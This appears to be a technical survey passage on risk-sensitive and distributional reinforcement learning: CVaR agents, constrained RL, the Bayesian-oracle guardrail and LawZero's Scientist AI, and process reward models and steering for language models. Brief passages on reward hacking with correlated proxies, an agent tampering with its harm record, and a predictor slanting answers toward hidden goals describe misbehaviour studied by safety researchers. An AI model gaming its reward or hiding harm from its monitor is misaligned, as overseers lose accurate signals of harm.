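Changing the objective in step 2 produces a different kind of agent, but the method can fail for some objectives. Suppose the objective is to maximise the probability of a return above zero. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and another gives no reward and lets the robot wait. Waiting one more step leaves the probability of success at 100%, so the method can produce a policy that waits forever and never succeeds. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that the method works for this objective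 if runs have a maximum length.

They also built a neural-network agent, DηN (pronounced "din"), which is QR-DQN with the stock as an extra input. They tested it on a 4-by-4 grid with a safe exit worth 1 point and a risky exit worth 3. Both squares next to the risky exit deducted 2 points with probability ½. They trained the agent 30 times, and each trained agent played 200 episodes at each of several risk levels without retraining. At low α the agent went to the safe exit, and as α rose it took the risky exit more often.

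So a single trained agent can act with different degrees of caution. But this grid had very little danger to avoid. Even an unlucky trip to the risky exit gives a reward of 3 − 2 = 1 before discounting, the same as the safe exit. With the discount factor of 0.997, the unlucky trip is worth 0.988 and the safe one 0.994. The cautious agent therefore gives up a 50% chance of about 2 extra points to avoid losing 0.006.

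Some episodes also ended with a return of 0, which is worse than either exit. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute these episodes to estimation errors. If the agent wrongly predicts no shortfall for any action, all actions look equally good, so it moves at random.

### Rewarding progress towards the target

Bäuerle and Ott's original method learns the average final shortfall for each state and stock, without needing return distributions. But it gives no reward along the way, so each update sets a value to γ times the average value at the next step. If all values start at zero, they stay at zero. Muni and colleagues proved that zero is the only bounded solution. The method finds the right answer only if the initial guess has a special unbounded form, which is hard to enforce in a neural network.

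Their remedy is to pay the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall:

$$\tilde r=\max(-c,\,0)-\max(-(c+r),\,0)$$

With a target of 20, an easy parcel earns 10 and the corridor then earns another 10. The shortcut would earn 10 if clear, because points beyond the target don't count, or 4 if blocked, for an average of 7. After a hard parcel, the corridor earns 10, while the shortcut earns 20 or 4, for an average of 12. The agent makes the same choices as before but now gets feedback at every step. Muni and colleagues proved that the new update is a contraction from any bounded initial guess.

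This method also learns only averages, so CVaR alone doesn't require a return distribution once the stock is part of the state. However, distributional dynamic programming can handle some objectives that methods based on averages can't.

A computer has to round the stock to a grid of values. With grid spacing Δ, this rounding lowers CVaR by at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α). The bound is weaker for more cautious users, who choose a smaller α. If rewards lie between −10 and 0, γ is 0.9, and 5,000 grid values cover stocks from −100 to 100, the bound is 0.36 for the ordinary average, 3.6 for CVaR at 10% and 36 for CVaR at 1%.

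Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a map with craters. The penalty is 1 for each step and 10 for a crater, and the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction. One training run produced policies for every risk level α from 1% to 100%. In 10,000 rollouts per policy, the cautious policies entered fewer craters, and at small α they had a better CVaR than the policy that maximised the average. The robot switched to a longer, safer route at an α of about 50% to 60%.

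Discounting also affects which runs count as bad, because a crater late in the run reduces the return less than an early one, although the damage to the robot may be the same. The experiments used tables of values, and Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

### The price of caution in larger tests

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) trains cautious agents offline. An implicit quantile network estimates each action's CVaR at 10%, and a diffusion network learns to generate actions with a high CVaR while imitating the dataset. The method applies CVaR at each step, but the tests measured the CVaR of complete runs.

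The tasks were simulated running and hopping, to which Fukazawa and colleagues added rare, large penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. The table compares their agent, RADAC, with FQL, which maximises the average, and ORAAC, an older cautious method. Each cell gives the average return and then the CVaR at 10%:

| Task and dataset | FQL | ORAAC | RADAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 844 / 754 | 796 / 743 | 917 / 805 |
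| Walker2d, medium-expert | 1,309 / 468 | 970 / 359 | 1,709 / 573 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 341 / −9 | 714 / 375 | 1,278 / 801 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 434 / 225 | 19 / −34 | 526 / 279 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 411 / 5 | 127 / −204 | 616 / 145 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 373 / −62 | −18 / −129 | 386 / −8 |

RADAC had the best average and the best CVaR on all six tasks, including in a comparison with four other methods. Caution doesn't have to lower the average here, since avoiding a large penalty improves both measures. But the agents differ in more than how they handle risk, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from using CVaR. Each CVaR figure is also the average of only the worst five of 50 runs.

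The price is easier to see when the agent has to obey a constraint. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, maximise reward while limiting the CVaR of a cost. They subtract the cost from the reward with a weight that rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. Their navigation tasks come from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, where each time step in violation of a rule costs 1. The baseline is PPO, a standard algorithm, without any constraint:

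| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, constrained | Reward, PPO | Reward, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The constrained agent lost 89% of the reward on Button and more than a third on Circle and Goal, but earned more on Push. These figures are averages over ten episodes, and an agent that broke the rules in 10% of episodes would still have a 35% chance of completing ten without breaking them.

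Lee and colleagues also apply CVaR to moments rather than whole runs, averaging the costs over the worst share of the agent's discounted time. Their measure can't distinguish a robot that is in trouble for 1% of every run from one that is in trouble throughout one run in a hundred.

DηN can trade speed against a required minimum reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues tested it on a task where an optimal agent needs at most 8, 9 or 10 steps to collect 1, 2 or 3 points and reach the exit. DηN took 11.6, 11.0 and 10.8 steps on average, and still fell short of the minimum by an average of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.05 points. It could miss the minimum because the task enforced it only with a penalty of 50 per missing point.

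### A four-legged robot on unfamiliar ground

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) used CVaR on a physical robot, the four-legged Unitree Go2. They trained several walking policies in simulation, each to maximise average return subject to a minimum CVaR at a different level. The simulation used flat ground, random changes to the joints and sensor noise. Training took about 15 minutes on one workstation.

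They chose a constraint because an agent that directly maximises CVaR at a low level learns little from its successful runs. In training with CVaR at 25%, their method started more slowly than PPO but reached a similar average return. It estimates CVaR from the returns of simulated runs and doesn't learn a return distribution.

Nobody knows in advance how cautious a robot should be on new ground. A bold policy may fail on rough terrain, and a cautious one may be needlessly slow on a flat floor. Zeng and Dixit choose the policy with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The robot tries each policy once. Then, each time, it runs the policy with the highest average return so far plus an uncertainty bonus, which shrinks as the robot tries that policy more often.

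Zeng and Dixit tested the policies in eight unfamiliar simulated settings and on the real robot on new terrain. Under disturbances, the average return and the CVaR were nearly twice those of PPO trained in the same simulation, and the bandit found the best policy within two minutes. The bandit compares policies by their average return in the current setting, so the robot keeps a cautious policy only if that policy has the highest average return there. The robot has to try the bold policies too, so it may fall while learning.

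### Blocking actions by their probability of harm

The methods described so far build caution into the agent. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a separate guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if this probability is above a threshold. Existing guardrails like this, called "shields", rely on a known model of the environment, but Bengio and colleagues want a bound on the probability of harm that holds when the true model is unknown.

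Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its predictions, the other members could outweigh the right one. Taking the most pessimistic prediction is safe, but it lets one far-fetched theory block almost every action. They therefore multiply each theory's predicted probability of harm by the theory's plausibility given the data. The theory with the highest product supplies the bound.

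Suppose there are three theories about how often the robot falls on a ramp, and the second is true:

| Predicted chance of a fall | Plausibility at first | Product | Plausibility after 20 crossings with one fall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 0.6% | 47% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.5% | 53% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

At first the third theory has the highest product, so the bound is 50%. With a threshold of 10%, the guardrail blocks the ramp, although it would have allowed the ramp if it had used the average prediction of 7.1%. After 20 crossings with one fall, the second theory has the highest product. The bound is now the correct 5%, while the average prediction is too low at 3.1%.

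The proof relies on the true theory becoming the most plausible one given enough independent data. The selected theory's product is at least as high as the true theory's, but its plausibility is no higher, so it must predict at least as much harm. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that are not independent. These hold only with a certain probability, which is lower for tighter bounds.

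The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list and has a plausibility above zero from the start. It also requires a definition of harm, which may be in ordinary language, with different readings treated as different theories. Data about harm is needed too, and Bengio and colleagues leave the question of how to supply it to future work. A computer must also estimate the plausibility of a vast number of theories, and Bengio and colleagues list errors in these estimates among the open problems.

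Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing such a predictor under the name Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its immediate goal is a guardrail that can be attached to existing AI models. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case that addresses the worry that a capable predictor could develop its own goals and slant its answers to serve them. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers, and the paper argues that under stated conditions this makes a dangerous predictor extremely unlikely.

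The safety case is a mathematical argument, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The argument doesn't cover misuse, honest one-off mistakes, or larger systems that act on the predictions. Honest mistakes matter for a guardrail because a predictor with no hidden goals can still underestimate a danger.

### When the reward does not record the harm

An agent can avoid only the bad outcomes that are penalised by its reward or cost signal. If the warehouse robot loses points for falling but not for crushing parcels, crushing parcels adds nothing to the lower tail of its return distribution. Maximising CVaR could even lead it to crush more parcels, for instance if it steadies itself by leaning on the shelves.

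One reply is to assume that the reward is only partly right. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a trusted reference policy and suppose that, in the situations it visits, the written reward has a correlation of r with the true one. They then train the agent for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. If g is the agent's gain in written reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, the true gain in the same units is at least

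$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

where χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the true gain is at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If the agent gets the same written gain by behaving much less like the reference policy, with χ² = 5, the bound falls to 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, and the agent may be doing harm. Across five test environments, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that only penalises departures from the reference policy.

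The guarantee doesn't cover behavior that never occurs under the reference policy, because the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be there. For example, if no trusted robot ever leaned on a shelf, the formula gives no assurance that leaning on shelves is safe.

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail could in principle learn about harms that nobody wrote into the reward. But they point out that an agent might tamper with the record of harm by reaching unusual situations where harm occurs but the system doesn't register it.

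### When the data contain no disasters

If the recorded runs contain no disaster, as with the robot that had crossed the ramp only 20 times, the action looks safe under every rule based on the learned distribution. The RAMAC tests avoid this problem by design, because their penalties are common enough to learn from.

Keeping the agent's actions close to those in its data partly helps. Fukazawa and colleagues proved that if two policies differ in at most a share d of their action probabilities, the CVaR of a score that spans a range R differs by at most Rd/α. For scores from −28 to 12 and α = 10%, moving 1% of the probability can change the CVaR by up to 4, ten times the possible change in the average. With the imitation loss, about 1% of RADAC's actions on the medium-expert datasets were unlike anything in the data, compared with 6% to 29% for ORAAC. But imitation is only as safe as the behaviour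 in the data, which may have avoided bad outcomes by luck.

Simulators can easily produce falls, as in Zeng and Dixit's training, but only if someone thought to simulate the relevant danger. The Bayesian guardrail can account for a danger that has never occurred, because a theory that predicts it can be on the list from the start. However, a lucky streak can make the guardrail underestimate the danger too. In the example with three theories, if the true rate is 5%, there is a 13% chance of 40 crossings without a fall. After such a streak, the first theory has the highest product and the bound drops to 1%. The theorem implies that such errors eventually stop, but it doesn't give the amount of data needed.

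### When conditions change

A policy that is safe on a dry floor may be dangerous on a wet one. CVaR gives some protection, because CVaR at level α equals the lowest average return possible if no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely. For the original ramp, with a fall in 5% of crossings, CVaR at 50% is 8, which is also the ramp's average return if falls become twice as common (12 − 40 × 0.1). An agent that maximises CVaR at 50% is therefore prepared for the fall rate to double. Zeng and Dixit give a related argument for their constraint, and the robot's performance on new terrain supports it. But CVaR offers no protection against a new kind of accident, because a probability of zero remains zero when multiplied.

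If only the costs change, the agent can keep what it has learned about the environment. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) does this with successor features and keeps the costs in a separate set of weights. When a danger zone moves, the agent relearns those weights. In a simple two-dimensional maze, it adapted within a few interactions. The method limits only the expected cost. The distributional successor measure could be used to estimate risk as well, since it can rank policies by CVaR under new rewards.

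Neither method helps if the floor becomes slippery. Zeng and Dixit's bandit can respond to that because it relies on the returns the robot actually gets. But it assumes that conditions stay the same while it compares the policies, so if the ground changes every minute, a comparison that takes up to two minutes may come too late.

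## Outcome distributions for language models

The terms for the warehouse robot also fit a language model solving a maths problem. The state is the text so far, including the problem. An action is the next token (a word or part of a word), the next reasoning step, or a tool call such as a web search. The policy is the language model, which picks tokens at random according to the probabilities it computes. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting.

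Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. So unless the model calls a tool whose results vary, the environment is deterministic and all the randomness comes from sampling the model's tokens.

### What a distribution adds to success or failure

With this reward, the return is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected return, p, determines every quantile and CVaR. A return distribution therefore adds no information to an accurate expected return.

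But nobody knows p exactly. Someone who reads half a solution may not be able to tell whether its approach will work. A distribution over the possible values of p can represent this epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose p is known to be 0.5 for partial solution A, while for partial solution B it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. A single attempt to finish either solution has a 50% chance of success. With seven attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99% for A but only 76% for B, because if B's approach is bad, each of the seven attempts has only a 10% chance of success.

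### Learning success rates from repeated completions

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, often with an estimate of p. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that even the best of these models tend to overestimate p, especially for weak language models and hard problems. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, replace the single score with a distribution over p. They build the training data as follows:

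1. A language model writes several solutions to each of 500 maths problems.
2. It then starts again from each partial solution and completes it several times.
3. For each partial solution, the researchers record the share of correct completions, the reward model's original score and its hidden state, which is the list of numbers that its network computes from the text.

A second network learns the distribution of success rates for a given hidden state. It uses optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance, to map each quantile level to a success rate. The network computes this map as the slope of a convex function. That slope never decreases, so the predicted 60% quantile can't be lower than the predicted 50% quantile. A user can ask for any quantile level after training. Park and colleagues had used quantile regression, which learns a few levels chosen in advance and doesn't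 guarantee that the predicted quantiles are in order.

The observed success rates are noisy. If the true success probability p is 0.5, exactly four of eight completions succeed only 27% of the time. Some of the spread the network learns is therefore sampling noise, which more completions would reduce.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, account for this noise explicitly. Their network predicts a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean μ and concentration κ. Training makes the observed number of successes in 16 completions as probable as possible. The standard deviation of the predicted p is

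$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

With μ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25 for κ = 3 and 0.05 for κ = 99, so two partial solutions can have the same score but very different reliability.

### Results against quantile regression

Ma and colleagues tested their method with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used four measures, all of which are better when lower. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted and observed success rates, and a second version of it counts only overestimates. The calibration error groups similar predictions and compares each group's average with its observed success rate. The quantile loss is the asymmetric loss from quantile regression, averaged over 11 levels, and is the only one of the four that tests the whole distribution. The table leaves out the second version of the Brier score. It gives averages over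 the six language models, using the strongest of three reward models:

| Problems and measure | Original score | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Brier score | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.126 |
| MATH500, calibration error | 0.280 | 0.160 | 0.093 |
| MATH500, quantile loss | – | 0.142 | 0.088 |
| AIME, Brier score | 0.576 | 0.297 | 0.205 |
| AIME, calibration error | 0.662 | 0.484 | 0.325 |
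| AIME, quantile loss | – | 0.202 | 0.132 |

The MATH500 figures include problems from the training data, so AIME, a harder competition, is the fairer test. Optimal transport did better on AIME on average, but its predictions were still off by about 32 percentage points. Some of the improvement required little knowledge of individual solutions. The weakest language model solves fewer than 1% of AIME problems, so a predictor that always gave it a success rate near zero would score very well on that model.

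The comparison may also understate how well quantile regression performs. Ma and colleagues used the mean of their own distribution as its point prediction but the median for quantile regression, and the Brier score favours means. This choice doesn't affect the quantile loss. In the original tests by Park and colleagues, quantile regression reduced the average Brier score on AIME from 0.307 to 0.056, far below either method's score in the table. The starting scores also differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it remains unclear which method is better.

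Neither method can make up for a poor reward model. With the weakest of the three reward models, both methods worsened the Brier score on AIME, by an average of 52% for optimal transport and 62% for quantile regression.

A success rate also depends on the policy, just as a return distribution does. If a strong model finishes a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time, a scorer that predicts the strong model's rate exactly will overestimate the weak model's by 50 percentage points. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, found such overestimates when they used a scorer with a weaker model than the one that produced its training data. They combine several scorers, giving more weight to those that fit held-out data and to those with lower predictions. Ma and colleagues avoid the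 mismatch by collecting completions from each language model separately, which requires new data for every model.

### Deciding how many attempts to sample

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

rounded up. For C = 99%, this is 7 attempts when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1.

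For partial solution B, inserting the average p of 0.5 gives 7 attempts, which we have seen is too few. Park and colleagues insert a low quantile instead. B's 10% quantile is 0.1, so their rule gives 44. Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over M quantiles p₁, …, p_M of the predicted distribution, and choose the smallest N for which

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_m)^N\right]\ge C$$

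For B this gives 38 attempts. Both methods stop at a maximum of 64.

When Park and colleagues used the original scores, the rule allotted about one attempt per problem, so accuracy hardly improved on a single attempt. With calibrated scores, one of the stronger models solved 85.7% of the MATH500 problems using 31% of the maximum budget, compared with 86.4% using the full budget and 75.6% using a single attempt. On AIME, the rule used 91% to 100% of the budget. It allots the most attempts to problems that the model can't solve, although Park and colleagues note that the system could say "I don't know" instead.

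Ma and colleagues report that accuracy rose smoothly as their rule allowed more attempts, while the original scores led to almost the same number of attempts at every setting. A harder test would compare their rule with a fixed number of attempts equal to the rule's average. Both rules also aim for at least one correct attempt, so the system still has to identify the correct one.

Li and colleagues' system stops sampling when the best solution's score is clearly ahead, allowing for the uncertainty in all the scores. Otherwise, it goes back to a weak or uncertain step in a competing solution and tries again from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, the system used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and improved accuracy on all four benchmarks, with both reward models tested.

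They also tried the same procedure with an ordinary scorer and √(μ(1 − μ)) as the uncertainty. This is the standard deviation of the success-or-failure outcome, so it measures chance rather than uncertainty about p. On one benchmark, accuracy was 22.4% instead of 26.0%, and the system used 27% more tokens. The scorers also differed, but the result is consistent with uncertainty about p being the more useful signal here.

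### Steering a language model with Q♯

Distributions can also guide the choice of each token. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, steer a fixed language model, called the reference model, with a smaller network that predicts the distribution of the final reward. The aim is a high reward with little departure from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence. A constant η sets the price of departing. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token y after text x by a weight:

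$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[e^{Z/\eta}\right]$$

Here Z is the reward if the reference model finishes the text after that token. The training works as follows:

1. The steered model writes up to a random point.
2. The reference model finishes the solution, and a program checks the answer.
3. The system stores each partial solution from that point on with the final reward.
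4. The small network learns to predict the reward distribution from all the stored data. The process then repeats with the improved network.

The targets are real rewards, so the method needs neither bootstrapping nor the distributional Bellman equation. The learned distribution doesn't depend on η, so a user can change η without retraining.

An example by Zhou and colleagues shows why the average reward isn't enough. One branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the other, the reference model gets a reward of 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, but with η = 0.1 the weights are about 2.7 and 1,102, so the steered model strongly favors the second branch. This is right because the 5% is the reference model's success rate, and the steered model can select the better continuation once it is on that branch.

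The same reasoning caused errors in DiSPO when good outcomes depended on luck. Q♯'s theory avoids that problem by assuming a deterministic environment. If the second branch were a tool call that worked 5% of the time by chance, the formula would still favor it, and the average reward would be 0.05 instead of 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on school maths (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), with a steering network of 1 billion parameters. CD is an earlier method that steers by the average reward. These are the percentages of problems solved with one attempt:

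| Reference model and test | Alone | CD | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MATH | 60.6 | – | 63.1 |

The gains over CD are small, but Q♯ achieved them with less than half the KL divergence in all four comparisons. The last row shows that a small network can improve a model 70 times its size without changing that model's weights.

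The rewards in these tests were 0 or 1, so the network only had to learn the probability of a 1. Even so, training it as a classifier worked better than training it with squared error (82.3% against 81.4% on GSM8K validation problems, and 67.4% against 65.4% on MATH). The advantage probably comes from the form of the loss, which is also one of the explanations proposed for C51's success.

*Start Classifying* (2026) supports this explanation. It trains a language model with PPO, but replaces the usual critic with one that predicts a probability distribution over 101 bins. The rest of the algorithm receives only the mean of that distribution. Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 15.9% to 18.7%, and the Brier score of the critic's predictions fell by 19%. A critic with only two bins, success and failure, reached 15.5%, so classification alone wasn't enough. The smoothed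 targets, which spread probability over neighbouring bins, seem to matter too.

Other methods use quantiles in language-model training. *DVPO* (2025) averages the quantiles of several predictors, and *DFPO* (2026) estimates, at each quantile level, how much better or worse a run is going than expected.

### Predicting the result of a web action

A browser agent can benefit from predicting what a click will do before making it. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) trains a language model to describe the page that would follow each candidate action. Earlier models learned to reproduce the next page or a summary of it, which can obscure or omit the change that matters.

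The training data come from 2,839 recorded browsing runs. Where several runs reached the same page and then took different actions, the data include the result of each action. The model writes a description of one action's result. A second language model is given only this description and two real pages, one from that action and one from an alternative, and has to pick the page that matches the description. The first model receives a reward if the choice is correct.

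The model predicts one result per action, without probabilities. Its accuracy was measured with the same matching test on held-out data, where guessing would score 50%. The new model scored 80.8%, and two earlier web models scored 74.5% and 70.2%. A model trained on the same data to reproduce the whole page scored 47.8%. The new model still scored highest when two other language models did the matching.

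The predictions also helped an agent choose actions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 13.9% of the tasks in the WebArena-Lite benchmark when it proposed one action at a time. The completion rate rose to 21.8% when it proposed five actions and chose one, and to 28.5% when it also used the predicted results to choose.

However, the matching test measures only whether a description distinguishes one page from another. Suppose a click on "Pay" works nine times in ten and otherwise charges the customer twice. A description of the successful payment would usually pass the test, but the agent would learn nothing about the double charge. A model also wouldn't score higher for giving the correct odds, because each case contains only one real result for the action.

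In *R-WoM* (2025), a computer-use agent simulates several steps ahead for each candidate action and takes the action with the highest estimated reward. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) lets an agent decide at each step whether to act or to consult a simulator, which returns a single predicted state.
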